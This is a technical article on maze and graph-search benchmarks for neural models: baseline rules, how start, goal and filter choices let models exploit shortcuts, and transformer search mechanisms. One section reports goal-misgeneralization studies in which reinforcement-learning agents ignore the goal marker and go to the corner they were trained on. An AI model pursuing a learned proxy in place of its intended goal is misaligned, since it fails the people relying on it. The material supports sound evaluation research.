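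The rule fails at any junction where the correct branch first leads away from the goal and a wrong one leads closer. In the small maze with cells A to L, this happens at F, where the rule picks J instead of B.

How often the solution path itself leads toward the goal follows from a short calculation. Let M be the number of moves from start to goal without walls, and L the number of moves on the solution path. On a square grid, every move changes the wall-free distance to the goal by exactly one, up or down. If t moves reduce it and a moves increase it, then

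t + a = L

t − a = M

because the distance starts at M and ends at 0. Adding the two lines gives t = (L + M)/2, so the share of moves that lead toward the goal is

t/L = (1 + M/L)/2

In the small maze, M is 5 and L is 7, which gives 6/7. Only the move from F to B goes away from the goal.

The next table applies the formula to 100×100 mazes with the start and goal in opposite corners, where M is 198. The values are calculations from the typical path lengths given earlier for each generator, not measurements on a set of mazes.

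| Generator | Typical L | Share of moves toward the goal | Moves away from the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary tree | 198 | 100% | 0 |
| Simplified Prim | 229 | 93% | about 15 |
| Sidewinder | 259 | 88% | about 30 |
| Kruskal, true Prim | 409 | 74% | about 105 |
| Wilson | 449 | 72% | about 125 |
| Recursive backtracker | 1,899 | 55% | about 850 |

If L is the average path length in a set of mazes, the formula gives the share among all their solution moves taken together. Averaging each maze's own share gives a somewhat higher figure, because short solutions then count as much as long ones.

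### Why agreement on moves doesn't solve mazes

A rule that agrees with 93% of solution moves can still fail many mazes, because a solver that never backs up fails the whole maze at its first wrong turn. In the small maze, six of the seven solution moves lead toward the goal, but the rule still gets stuck in K.

Binary tree mazes give a more extreme case. Suppose the start is in the upper left corner and the goal in the lower right. All 198 moves on the solution path lead toward the goal, as they would if the start and goal were swapped. But about half the cells on the path have openings both to the right and downward, and although both lead closer to the goal, only one is correct. Following the rule means guessing at nearly a hundred junctions, so it essentially never reaches the goal. If the start and goal are swapped, the same rule never makes a wrong move in the same maze.

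The share of solution moves that lead away from the goal can also make the rule look worse than it is. In a backtracker maze the share is 45%, but most of those moves are in corridors, where there is only one way forward and the rule takes it.

The same corridors inflate a model's score per move. A corner-to-corner solution to a backtracker maze has roughly 210 junctions among its 1,899 moves. A model that follows corridors and guesses between two branches at each junction would get about 94% of the moves right if the scorer put it back on the correct path after every mistake. Its chance of getting the whole maze right would be one in 2²¹⁰.

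A paper should therefore report the share of whole mazes each rule solves, scored the same way as the model. If it gives the model's accuracy per move, it should also give that figure for each rule, ideally counted only at junctions.

### What solving agents measure

Solvers that can backtrack show how much knowing the goal's direction helps. In *Analysis of Maze Generating Algorithms* (2019), Gabrovšek ran such solvers on mazes from six generators to find out which generator makes the hardest ones. According to Bellot and colleagues, the four agents were a random walk, a depth-first search, a depth-first search with a heuristic, and a breadth-first search. Gabrovšek measured difficulty by the average number of steps each agent needed. Milanowski and Pochtar report in *A Comparative Study of Maze Solving and Maze Creation Algorithms* that the study also counted dead ends and the intersections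 the agents visited.

*Implementation and Analysis of Maze Generating Algorithms* (Shaikh, 2020), a student project modelled on this experiment, reports step counts for 100 mazes of 20×20 cells from each of four generators. The plain depth-first agent always tries west, north, east and south in that order, while the heuristic version first tries the neighbour closest to the goal. The project labels its figures as averages, but they only make sense as totals over the 100 mazes. Dividing them by 100 gives 42 dead ends per maze for the backtracker and 117 for Wilson, or 10.5% and 29% of cells, which is normal for these generators. The step counts below are also divided by 100.

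| Generator | Depth-first, fixed order | Depth-first, closest to the goal first | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive backtracker | 339 | 162 | 48,194 |
| Wilson | 296 | 133 | 17,157 |
| Aldous-Broder | 297 | 121 | 19,949 |
| Hunt and kill | 171 | 114 | 19,763 |

Preferring the goal's side cuts the number of steps by more than half on the first three generators and by a third on hunt and kill. It helps even on backtracker mazes, where the solution leads away from the goal almost as often as toward it. Part of the gain may come from a weak baseline, since trying west and north first would be a poor order for a goal in the lower right corner.

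Small differences in this table mean little. Wilson's algorithm and Aldous-Broder both pick every possible maze with equal probability, so any gap between their rows is due to chance. That gap is about 11% for the heuristic agent and 16% for the random walk.

The random walk's step count mostly reflects the length of the solution. In a perfect maze with N cells and a solution L steps long, a random walk from start to goal and back takes 2(N − 1)L steps on average, however the false branches are arranged. The count for the backtracker's mazes is 2.8 times the count for Wilson's, mainly because the backtracker's solutions are longer. Bellot and colleagues criticize step counts in general for depending on solution length.

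Which generator makes the hardest mazes therefore depends on the agent. The random walk needs the most steps on backtracker mazes, but Shaikh ranks Aldous-Broder as hardest overall, after adding up steps, intersections and dead ends. Peachey (2022), in *A Literature Review of Maze Generation Guided by Difficulty Scoring*, concludes that difficulty has no unified measure and that the right one probably depends on who or what is solving the maze. Anyone who describes test mazes as "difficult" needs to specify the solver.

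Milanowski and Pochtar compared seven algorithms on mazes from 10×10 to 100×100 cells, with ten mazes of each size. They gave points for speed, examining few cells and finding a short path. Best-first search, which always continues from the cell closest to the goal, came first at every size, ahead of A*. They found no firm explanation for A*'s lower rank, but it may be because A* does extra work to make sure its path is the shortest, which is unnecessary in a perfect maze, where only one path leads to the goal. It is unclear which generator their result applies to, because the paper attributes the mazes to recursive backtracking in one passage and to a random walk in another.

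All of these agents except the random walk search, because they record untried branches and return to them. Their step counts show how informative a cue is on a given set of mazes, but not how many of those mazes a model could solve with that cue alone. Measuring that requires a separate run of the rule without backing up.

### Following a wall

A wall follower keeps the wall on one side as it moves. The left-hand version turns left whenever it can, otherwise goes straight, otherwise turns right, and turns round at a dead end. It uses only the direction it is facing and which neighbouring cells are open.

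In a perfect maze, this always reaches the goal. On the small maze, the left-hand rule goes A, E, F, B, C, D, H, L, which happens to be the solution path. The right-hand rule enters every false branch on the way:

A, E, F, J, I, J, K, J, F, B, C, G, C, D, H, L

That takes 15 moves. Deleting every detour that leaves a cell and returns to it, here the ones from F and C, gives the solution path. A tester should score both the full trail and the shortened path, because a model that returns a finished path may have deleted the detours internally.

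The two trails take 7 + 15 = 22 moves, twice the number of openings. This holds for every perfect maze whose start and goal are dead ends, because a complete trip around the walls passes through each opening once in each direction, and the left-hand and right-hand trails together cover that trip exactly once. If the generator treats left and right alike, either hand needs N − 1 moves on average. The rule is slow, but a limit of 2(N − 1) moves is always enough.

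On a perfect maze, a wall follower visits cells in the same order as a depth-first search that tries the leftmost opening first. Unlike the search, it keeps no record of where it has been, so it can circle forever in a maze with loops. On a 3×3 grid without inner walls, a follower that starts in a corner with its hand on the outer wall keeps circling the eight border cells and never enters the middle one. If the start and goal are both on the outer edge and the hand begins on the outer wall, the follower still reaches the goal, but perhaps not by the shortest path. With the wall between K and L removed from the small maze, a right-hand follower takes the five-move route and a left-hand follower takes the seven-move one.

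Researchers have seen trained agents behave this way. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards by trial and error. Their method, ACCEL, starts with empty rooms, adds or removes blocks and moves the goal. It keeps the versions on which the agent seems to fall furthest short of the best possible result. The agent has a memory but sees only a small part of the maze. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), a thesis that covers the same work, describes this as a 5×5 patch in front of the agent.

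The researchers then tested the agents on perfect mazes of 51×51 tiles, far larger than the training levels, with a limit of more than 5,000 steps. The ACCEL agents reached the goal 53% of the time, compared with 25% for the next best method. The other methods failed. Parker-Holder and colleagues note that the successful agents "approximately follow the left-hand rule".

A hand-written wall follower would have been a useful comparison. If walls take up their own tiles, a 51×51-tile maze has 25×25 cells, and a complete trip around the walls takes 2,496 forward steps. Even if every quarter turn also counts as a step, the total should be at most about 4,000. A program that followed the rule exactly would therefore have solved every maze within the step limit, while the best trained agents solved 53%.

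Following a wall is a sensible way to explore for an agent that sees only a small patch of the maze and so cannot compare whole routes in advance. The result is good evidence that ACCEL produces agents that can cope with much larger mazes than they trained on, but poor evidence that those agents plan.

### Filling dead ends

The next maze shows dead-end filling round by round. In each cell's label, the first digit is the row and the second is the column. The start is 11 and the goal is 44.

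```
11---12   13---14
      |    |    |
21---22---23   24
 |         |
31   32---33---34
 |    |         |
41   42   43---44
```

Filling takes three rounds:

- round 1 closes 24, 41, 42 and 43
- round 2 closes 14, 31 and 32, which have now become dead ends
- round 3 closes 13 and 21

Seven cells remain, and they are the solution path.

```
11---12
      |
     22---23
           |
          33---34
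                |
               44
```

Removing the wall between 23 and 24 creates a loop through 23, 13, 14 and 24. The correct answer stays the same, because anyone who enters the loop has to come back through 23 to reach the goal. But 24 now has two open neighbours, so round 1 closes only 41, 42 and 43. Round 2 closes 31 and 32, round 3 closes 21, and then no dead ends are left.

```
11---12   13---14
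      |    |    |
     22---23---24
           |
          33---34
                |
               44
```

The loop remains in the output. A scorer that requires the exact path would mark the output wrong, while one that counts matching cells would give it 13 out of 16.

The same thing happens with a loop anywhere in the maze. Each cell on a loop has two open neighbours that are also on the loop, so none of them can be the first to become a dead end. Dead-end filling alone therefore solves every perfect maze but fails on every maze with a loop, which makes it easy to rule out as a model's method. If percolation opens each remaining wall of a 10×10 perfect maze with probability 0.01, 56% of the mazes get at least one loop. At 0.1, practically all do.

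*Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* trains models on two sets of mazes. The first contains backtracker mazes from 5×5 to 30×30, all of which dead-end filling solves. The second contains grids in which 30% to 50% of the cells are walls. These grids have many possible solutions, and dead-end filling would leave nearly all of them unsolved. Good scores on the second set therefore rule out plain dead-end filling there, but they don't show what the models do on the first.

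A tester should also try a stronger version, which closes any part of the maze that connects to the rest through a single cell and contains neither the start nor the goal. This removes the loop at 23 and leaves the correct path. It still fails when two separate routes lead to the goal, because it closes neither route and can't compare their lengths. To exclude this family of rules, a test needs loops on the way to the goal, with routes of different lengths.

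Dead-end filling is especially relevant to networks that receive the maze as an image. In each round, every cell can be updated at the same time, using only that cell and its four neighbours. A network that repeatedly combines neighbouring pixels could do this without representing a route.

### Looking a fixed distance down each branch

The last rule checks each branch at a junction up to k moves ahead and rejects any branch whose passages all end within that distance. If one branch remains, the rule takes it. If several remain, it either takes the one that leads closest to the goal or picks one at random.

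A rule that looks a fixed number of moves ahead counts as search under the definition used here, because it rejects branches based on what lies further along them. It still belongs among the baselines because its range is fixed. A model that has learned to look three moves ahead can search to that depth, but it will fail on mazes that require looking ten moves ahead, and a test made up of easy junctions won't reveal that limit.

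On the small maze, k = 2 is enough because the look-ahead at F is 2. With k = 1, the check shows only that J is not itself a dead end, so the rule uses the goal's direction instead, which leads the wrong way.

In a perfect maze, the rule is always right if no false branch off the solution path is deeper than k moves. It may also succeed on deeper branches if the goal comes into view or the guess is lucky. Each round of dead-end filling makes a false branch one move shallower, so k rounds remove exactly the branches that a look-ahead of k can reject. In the 4×4 maze, the deepest false branches are three moves deep, and filling took three rounds. A network that fills dead ends but has enough layers for at most k rounds will leave branches partly filled where this rule would have to guess.

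The choice of start and goal affects this rule more than the others. Backtracker mazes have much smaller false branches when the start and goal are the ends of the longest path than when they are in opposite corners. A look-ahead of ten could therefore do well on a test that uses the ends of the longest path and badly on one that uses opposite corners.

Loops cause a different problem for the rule. A branch that rejoins the solution path never reaches a dead end, so the rule doesn't reject it, even if it is a long detour. Running the rule with k = 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 and plotting the share of mazes solved shows how far ahead a solver needs to look on a particular test set. If the curve is nearly flat after k = 2, the test can't support a claim about deeper search.

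### Which rules work on which mazes

In the table below, "always" follows from how the mazes are built, while "rarely" is an expectation for large grids. On a 5×5 grid, the path may pass only one or two junctions, and a poor rule can score well by luck, so finding the actual success rate requires running the rule on the test set. For perfect mazes, the wall-following column applies only if the program deletes the detours from the trail.

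| Mazes | Fixed direction | Toward the goal | Wall following | Dead-end filling | Look-ahead of k moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary tree, start or goal in the easy corner | always, if run toward that corner | always, if run toward that corner | always | always | always if no false branch is deeper than k |
| Sidewinder, start or goal in the top row | always, if run toward that row | rarely | always | always | as above |
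| Recursive backtracker | rarely | rarely | always | always | as above; easier with the longest path as solution |
| Wilson, Kruskal, both kinds of Prim | rarely | rarely | always | always | as above |
| Perfect maze plus percolation | rarely | more often as p rises | reaches the goal if both ends and the hand are on the outer wall, but maybe not by the shortest path | never, once there is a loop | unreliable, since false branches may not end |
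| 30% to 50% of cells blocked at random | rarely | sometimes, if start and goal are close | as above | almost never | unreliable |
| No walls | always, if the goal is in the matching corner | always | as above | never | no help, since no branch ends |

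## Check how starts, goals and filters were chosen

A generator makes the walls, but a test also needs a start, a goal and usually criteria for discarding unsuitable mazes. These choices can change a score as much as the generator can.

This table shows how much depends on the start alone in the small maze with cells A to L. Every row has the same walls and the same goal, L.

| Start | Solution path | Detour ratio | Junctions on the path | Moving toward the goal succeeds |
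|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 moves | 1.4 | 2 | never |
| K | 7 moves | 7 | 3 | one time in eight |
| D | 2 moves | 1 | 0 | always |

K is next to L, but the path between them goes round most of the maze. The rule of moving toward the goal gives a tie at each of the three junctions on the way, so following it works only if every guess is right.

### What each placement lets a model rely on

Tests of language models often put the start and goal in opposite corners. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) does this with backtracker and Prim mazes, and *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) does it with backtracker mazes that have loops. The goal is in the same place in every maze of a given size, so a model trained on such mazes doesn't need to read the goal marker. A general-purpose model can't have learned the placement from mazes it has never seen, but a habit of heading for the far corner would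 still help it. The test couldn't detect that habit.

Choosing both cells at random removes this regularity but produces many short paths. In *Efficient Reasoning with Flow Language Models* (2026), random pairs on 10×10 perfect mazes are 26.44 moves apart on average, with a standard deviation of 14.78. Some pairs are only one move apart and need no navigation. A perfect maze with N cells has N − 1 openings and N(N − 1)/2 pairs of cells, so the chance of choosing such a pair is 2/N, which is 2% on a 10×10 grid and 8% on a 5×5 grid.

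A third option is to use the two ends of the longest path, as *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) does on 10×10 backtracker mazes. In a perfect maze, both ends are always dead ends, because otherwise the path could continue. No cell is farther from the start than the goal, so the deepest branch at each junction leads to the goal, or ties with the branch that does. A model could therefore solve nearly every maze by comparing branches and taking the deepest, without searching for the goal or knowing where it is. Choosing a nearer goal in the same maze would expose this shortcut.

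If every path starts at a dead end, the first move is forced, and Knutson and colleagues found that networks trained this way lose accuracy on other starts. If every goal is a dead end, a model that always follows a passage to its end never overshoots. When goals are random cells, about 90% of them in a large backtracker maze have a passage continuing beyond them, so the model has to stop at the right cell.

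### Agents trained with the goal in one corner

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested what an agent learns when the goal is always in the same place. They used the Maze game from Procgen, a set of video games with program-generated levels. The player is a mouse that has to reach a piece of cheese in a maze made with Kruskal's algorithm. The original game puts the cheese in a random place, but they put it in the upper right corner of every training maze. The agent was a neural network without memory that saw the game as an image and trained by reinforcement learning on 100,000 mazes for 200 million time steps.

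When the researchers then put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the upper right corner.

The agent could still find its way to the corner in mazes it had never seen, even though the route differs from maze to maze because Kruskal's algorithm has no directional bias. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable under a distribution shift but pursues the wrong goal. The experiment shows that an agent can score perfectly with a fixed goal while ignoring the goal marker, but it doesn't settle whether the agent searched for its route.

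The success rate alone can hide this failure, because an agent that ignores the goal may still run into it. In the small maze, an agent that always walks from A to L passes through seven of the 11 cells where the goal could be, so it would reach a randomly placed goal 64% of the time. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent in another game, CoinRun, would hit the coin without being able to see it. A maze test with moved goals needs a similar baseline, and should also record where the agent goes when it misses.

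The researchers also trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region in the upper right, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but agents still used location as a cue unless the region was quite large. The paper plots this result without giving percentages.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of these agents, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5×5 region. They picked about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate, so the agent could not reach the cheese simply by heading for the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances together predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. These were the straight-line distance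 from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the point of separation to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and in steps. The straight-line distance from that point to the cheese mattered even after accounting for the number of steps, so the agent's choice depended partly on how close the cheese was in a straight line, regardless of the walls.

One remedy is to move the goal in some of the training mazes. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. But *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports that in its own version of the cheese maze, agents given ordinary training kept going to the corner until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere.

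The paper's theory suggests why a small share may not be enough. If 1% of the training mazes have the cheese elsewhere, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of the reward available in training. Training that stops slightly short of the best possible result can therefore leave the habit in place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried ACCEL, the method behind the wall-following agents, and a related method. Both concentrate training on the levels where the agent does worst. Both prevented the habit when 1% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere, and some versions did so with a smaller share. When none of the original mazes had it elsewhere, ACCEL could still prevent the habit, but only if its edits could move the cheese.

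Abdel Sadek and colleagues also used a test that works for any maze model. They kept the walls and start fixed, put the cheese in each of 122 positions in turn, and mapped the agent's results by position. A model that relies on a favoured region will do well when the cheese is there and worse when it is elsewhere. An average over random mazes would hide this difference.

Even when the goal is placed at random, its appearance can leave it unclear what the model has learned to seek. In a second experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line at random positions, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line was in the way. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same result on 5×5 mazes without dead ends. A model may therefore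 fail a test with a different goal marker for reasons unrelated to its ability to navigate.

### A fixed far corner compared with random goals

In *Video Models Reason Early*, Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026) report a large difference between fixed and random goals. They gave video generators a picture of a grid with an elf in the top left cell, a gift and some frozen lakes, and asked for a video of the elf walking to the gift without entering a lake. A program then extracted the elf's route from the video. The gift was in the far corner in some grids and in a random cell in others.

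The scores below are for the model Wan2.2-14B. The researchers started many videos for each grid, completed the two that looked most promising and counted the grid as solved if either succeeded. The last column gives the number of steps to the far corner of an n×n grid with no obstacles, which is 2(n − 1).

| Grid | Gift in the far corner | Gift in a random cell | Minimum steps to the far corner |
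|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 100.0% | 97.2% | 6 |
| 6×6 | 27.5% | 84.2% | 10 |
| 8×8 | 7.5% | 62.2% | 14 |
| 10×10 | 0.0% | 41.2% | 18 |

At size 8, the mazes being compared differ in both goal position and path length. Ignoring lakes, a random goal is on average about 7 steps from the start, half the distance to the far corner. Newman and colleagues attribute the gap entirely to path length, citing a correlation of −0.81 between path length and success at this size. But this correlation can't separate the two effects, because the mazes with far-corner goals also have the long paths.

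Their breakdown by path length is more informative. The model reliably solves mazes with paths of up to 9 steps, even on large grids, but fewer than 10% of those with paths of 13 steps or more. Every far-corner maze at size 8 needs at least 14 steps, so a score of 7.5% is about what we would expect from path length alone. The same is true of the other three grid sizes.

This limit may also be weak evidence about planning. Newman and colleagues suspect the videos are too short for the elf to finish. When they let the model start a new video from the last frame of the previous one, success on paths of 10 to 13 steps rose from 16.4% to 67.3%, though this took up to three times as much computation.

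But path length doesn't explain everything. The researchers also built four "decoy" mazes, in which the gift is very close to the elf but a lake blocks the direct way. The detour takes only 4 or 5 steps, yet just 6% of individual videos succeeded, and the most common failure was walking into the lake. The success rate was 69% in four other mazes, where lakes covered more than 75% of the cells and a single corridor of 3 to 7 steps led to the gift. The samples are very small, but the large gap suggests that the model tends to move straight toward the goal.

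A tester can separate the two influences by keeping the same walls and start and comparing the far-corner goal with other goals the same number of steps away. If the scores differ, path length isn't the reason.

### What filters repair and what they add

Without a filter, easy mazes can dominate a test. In MazeBench, the test set from *AlphaMaze* (2025), half of the 100 mazes need at most four steps, and only 10 need nine or more. A model that can't look more than four steps ahead could still score 50%.

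The usual way to remove trivial cases is to set a minimum path length. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, for example, uses grids with random walls only if the shortest path is at least as long as the grid is wide. This filter also pushes the start and goal toward the edges. On a 10×10 grid without walls, a corner cell is at least 10 moves from 45 other cells, while each of the four centre cells is that far from only one. A random pair that passes the filter is therefore 45 times as likely to include a given corner as a given centre cell. Walls weaken this effect, because detours can make nearby cells many moves apart.

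Requiring shortest paths longer than 2(n − 1) moves on an n×n grid also guarantees a detour in every maze. The 20×20 version of Maze-Hard in *Loopholing All the Way* (2026) meets this condition, since its shortest paths have at least 71 cells.

Filtering by the distance between start and goal, ignoring walls, has a different effect from filtering by path length. The library from Ivanitskiy and colleagues offers both filters, which are easy to confuse. In the small maze, the pair K and L passes a minimum path length of seven moves but fails a minimum distance of two. A minimum distance filter removes mazes where the goal is close to the start but hard to reach, which are the mazes the video model failed to solve.

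*Library of Layers (LoL)* combines several filters. Its dataset contains 7.2 million backtracker mazes on an 8×8 grid, with the start and goal in random cells. Every maze had to meet these conditions:

- the solution path has at least 12 cells
- depth-first search backtracks at least once
- breadth-first search expands at least three cells off the path
- each of the five solving strategies has a unique trace
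- the maze is not a duplicate

The mazes were meant to train a model to reproduce five solving strategies, so they had to make the strategies distinguishable. The second condition removes mazes that depth-first search solves without a wrong turn, and the third ensures that breadth-first search has some false branches to explore.

But the second condition can introduce a new regularity if the search always tries directions in the same order. Suppose the order is up, right, down, left. On the small maze, the search goes straight from A to L, so the filter would discard the maze. If the search tried down first, it would enter J and have to come back, so the maze would meet the condition. Whether a maze stays in the dataset therefore depends on the order in which the solver tries directions, as well as on the walls.

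The filter also makes the first direction in that order a worse choice than chance. Suppose a solution path has k choices between two openings, and each opening is equally likely to be right. Among the mazes that pass, the search's first option at any given choice is right with probability

(2^(k−1) − 1)/(2^k − 1)

This is 0 for one choice, 1/3 for two and 3/7 for three. A model could exploit this by preferring the option that the search would try second. Solution paths in backtracker mazes have roughly one junction every nine moves, so a 12-cell path has only one or two junctions, and the effect could be substantial. The discarded mazes make a good extra test because a model that relies on this preference should do badly on them.

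Removing duplicates addresses a different problem, memorisation. *Efficient Reasoning with Flow Language Models* checks for duplicates by comparing only the walls. This is stricter than comparing whole examples, which would allow the same walls to appear in both the training and test sets with different goals.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues report that exact duplicates hardly ever occur, even in large datasets, but this can't hold on very small grids. A 4×4 grid has only 100,352 perfect mazes. If Wilson's algorithm generates 100,000 training mazes of this size, about 63% of new test mazes will have the same walls as a training maze. The share should be higher for the backtracker, which generates some mazes more often than others.

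On such small grids, removing duplicates also changes the mix of mazes. On the grid with two rows and three columns, for example, a large enough sample without duplicates contains each possible maze once, so Kruskal's bias toward opening the middle wall disappears. On larger grids, where few mazes repeat, the effect is negligible.

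## Build training graphs on which simple rules fail

Designing training examples on which simple rules fail is more direct than filtering out mazes after a generator has made them. Most research on this uses abstract graphs instead of mazes, because in a graph an edge can join any two vertices and the designer can choose the length of every branch. The models are transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Transformers process their input in a series of layers.

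### Random graphs rarely require looking far ahead

The standard random graph, the Erdős–Rényi graph, has n vertices, and each possible edge exists independently with probability p. Saparov and colleagues adapted it to directed graphs without cycles and called the result the naive distribution. Their program puts the vertices in a row and gives each one between one and four parents, chosen at random from the vertices before it. It then shuffles the vertex names, picks a start and a goal at random, and tries again if no path joins them.

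The model has to name the next vertex on a path to the goal, and the look-ahead, min(|P|, max |Sᵢ|), again measures the difficulty. One of the paper's examples consists of rules about an animal called Alice, which form this graph:

```
mammal → warm-blooded → can shiver
mammal → has fur → sheds
bird → warm-blooded
```

The start is "mammal" and the goal is "can shiver". The path to the goal has two steps. The only false branch, through "has fur", also has two, so the look-ahead is min(2, 2) = 2. Without the rule that furry animals shed, the false branch would end after one step and the look-ahead would be 1.

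In naive graphs, the look-ahead is usually 1 or 2, and larger values become exponentially rarer as they increase. With 41 vertices, a look-ahead above 6 is possible but almost never occurs. Picking the child with the most outgoing edges should beat chance, even though this rule doesn't look two steps ahead, because that child can usually reach more of the graph.

### A distribution balanced by look-ahead

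To make deep examples common, Saparov and colleagues built graphs around a chosen look-ahead L. Their balanced distribution works like this:

1. Make a chain of L edges from the start to the goal.
2. Add one or more false branches to the start, each with L or L + 1 edges.
3. Add a chain of random length that leads into the start.
4. Add further vertices with random parents and children, favouring vertices that already have many edges.
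5. Shuffle the vertex names.

With L = 3, one false branch and a single vertex leading into the start S, the first three steps could produce this graph, with goal G:

```
         A → B → G
       ↗
Q → S
       ↘
         X → Y → Z
```

A and X are indistinguishable until the third step. Without Q, S would be the only vertex with no incoming edge, and a model could use that as a cue. The vertices added in step 4 widen the graph's range of degrees (numbers of edges per vertex), so a model can't rely on every degree being low.

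The recipe doesn't remove every cue. The correct branch always starts out with exactly L edges, while a false one may have L + 1. With one false branch and room for an extra vertex, picking the shorter branch would be right three times in four, until the vertices from step 4 make the difference less reliable. But a model can only use this cue by following both branches nearly to their ends, so the cue saves little work.

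Saparov and colleagues trained small six-layer transformers on 883 million examples from each distribution. They also used a star distribution, in which several chains of equal length leave the start and the goal is at the end of one of them. They generated new examples throughout training and removed any that also appeared in the test sets. The graphs had at most 41 vertices, which limits the look-ahead to 20, because two branches of 20 vertices plus the start make 41.

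| Training graphs | Results on new graphs |
|---|---|
| Naive | low accuracy at larger look-aheads, even at 5, which does occur in training |
| Star | reasonable on balanced graphs, worse on naive ones |
| Balanced, look-ahead up to 20 | nearly perfect on all three distributions |
| Balanced, look-ahead up to 12 | also works at 13 and 14, but no further |

The architecture and the number of examples were the same throughout, so the naive model's failure came from its training graphs.

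### What the model does inside

A high score on three distributions is only indirect evidence of search, so Saparov and colleagues also examined how the model computes its answers. In a transformer, attention copies information from one position in the input to another. The researchers changed individual attention weights to see which affected the answer, then altered parts of the input to find what information each important weight depended on.

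They found an algorithm they call path-merging. For each vertex, the model stores a set of vertices reachable from it. If these sets cover everything within two steps, the model can copy the set of a vertex two steps away and merge it with the first vertex's set, extending that set's reach to four steps. One more layer can extend it to eight. The model does this for all vertices at once, and may also work backwards from the goal.

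This counts as search by the definition used here. The analysis covered 2,000 examples, 100 for each look-ahead from 1 to 20. Path-merging explained almost all of them in the trained models, and the analysis found no path-merging in an untrained model. Saparov and colleagues note that the trained models may also use other algorithms or heuristics on some examples.

The analysis also helps explain why a model trained up to 12 works only up to 14. The sets could double in size at every layer, but the model often merges smaller ones. It had more layers than its training examples needed, so training didn't require it to use them fully.

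### Larger graphs remain hard to learn

Saparov and colleagues found that balanced training became less reliable as the graphs grew. They trained eight-layer models 14 times for each maximum graph size, with 236 million examples per run, and the share of runs that reached 99.5% accuracy on the training distribution fell towards zero. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, they found no clear relation between a model's size and the amount of training it needed to learn the task.

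Letting the model work in steps helped only partly. In one version, the model received the vertices that a depth-first search had visited so far and had to name the next one. Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size tested, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) analyzes the same depth-first task mathematically and predicts how quickly a simplified transformer, with its first layer fixed in advance, learns to take the right step. The error fell at the predicted rate in a test on 64,325 search states from 300 random directed graphs, where 38% of the states required backtracking. The graphs had only 16 vertices, so the test doesn't show whether this holds on larger ones.

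Saparov and colleagues concluded that future transformers would not solve the search task with standard training, though they allowed that much larger models might. Their evidence comes from very small models trained from scratch. General-purpose models can already search mazes by writing out paths as they try them, as Rodríguez Salgado describes, so the conclusion shouldn't be extended to them.

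### Graphs too deep for the model

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) seem to give the opposite advice in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. Their model receives an undirected graph and predicts whether a path connects each pair of vertices. An answer counts as correct only if every pair is right.

Two-layer transformers trained on a billion Erdős–Rényi graphs with 20 vertices and p = 0.08 were almost perfect on new graphs of this kind. Their accuracy was close to zero on graphs made of two separate chains of ten vertices, and on graphs made of two separate cliques (groups in which every vertex is joined to every other). Adding layers or changing the training settings didn't help.

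The models were relying partly on vertex degrees, the number of neighbours each vertex has. At p = 0.08 the average degree is 1.5, and a random graph this sparse usually has one large connected piece and several small ones. In very large graphs with the same average degree, a vertex with one neighbour is in the large piece about 60% of the time, and a vertex with three neighbours about 93% of the time. Two vertices with many neighbours are therefore probably both in the large piece, which means a path connects them.

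This rule fails on two chains of equal length. The third vertices of the two chains have the same degree, so a rule based on degrees must give the same answer when it pairs the second vertex of the first chain with either of them, even though that vertex is connected only to the one in its own chain.

#### How far the layers can reach

The two-layer models failed even though two layers are enough for these chains. Ye and colleagues prove this for a simplified transformer that keeps each layer's output separate instead of adding it to the previous ones. With L layers (L here is the number of layers, not look-ahead), it can solve every graph whose diameter, the longest shortest path between any two connected vertices, is at most 3^L. Two layers can therefore handle a diameter of up to 9, which is exactly the diameter of a ten-vertex chain.

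The factor of three comes from how attention combines information. A matrix A can represent the graph, with a 1 wherever two vertices are joined and along the diagonal. An entry of Aᵏ is positive exactly when its two vertices are at most k steps apart. The first layer can compare the neighbours of two vertices, which gives A², and then copy the neighbours of the second vertex, which gives A³. Each later layer triples the distance again.

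The weights of a layer can also do something else. If a layer treats all vertex names alike, its weight matrix W has the form

W = P ⊗ I + Q ⊗ J

where I has ones only on the diagonal, J has ones everywhere, and ⊗ means that each entry of the small matrix P or Q multiplies a full copy of I or J. The part with I computes powers of A. Ye and colleagues call it the algorithmic channel. The part with J adds up whole rows of A, which gives the degrees. In the first layer, it contributes a score of the form

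b₀ + b₁dᵢ + b₂dⱼ + b₃dᵢdⱼ

for two vertices with degrees dᵢ and dⱼ. This is the heuristic channel, and it gives high scores to pairs of well-connected vertices wherever they are in the graph.

#### Why deep graphs reward counting degrees

In a single chain of five vertices, the two ends are four steps apart, so a one-layer model's algorithmic channel gives them a score of zero. The correct answer is "connected", and only the heuristic channel can raise the score. Relying on that channel causes no errors on this graph, because every pair of vertices is connected.

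In a graph made of two separate chains of four vertices, connected vertices are at most three steps apart, so the algorithmic channel can find every connected pair. The heuristic channel can only add wrong answers for the 16 pairs that lie in different chains.

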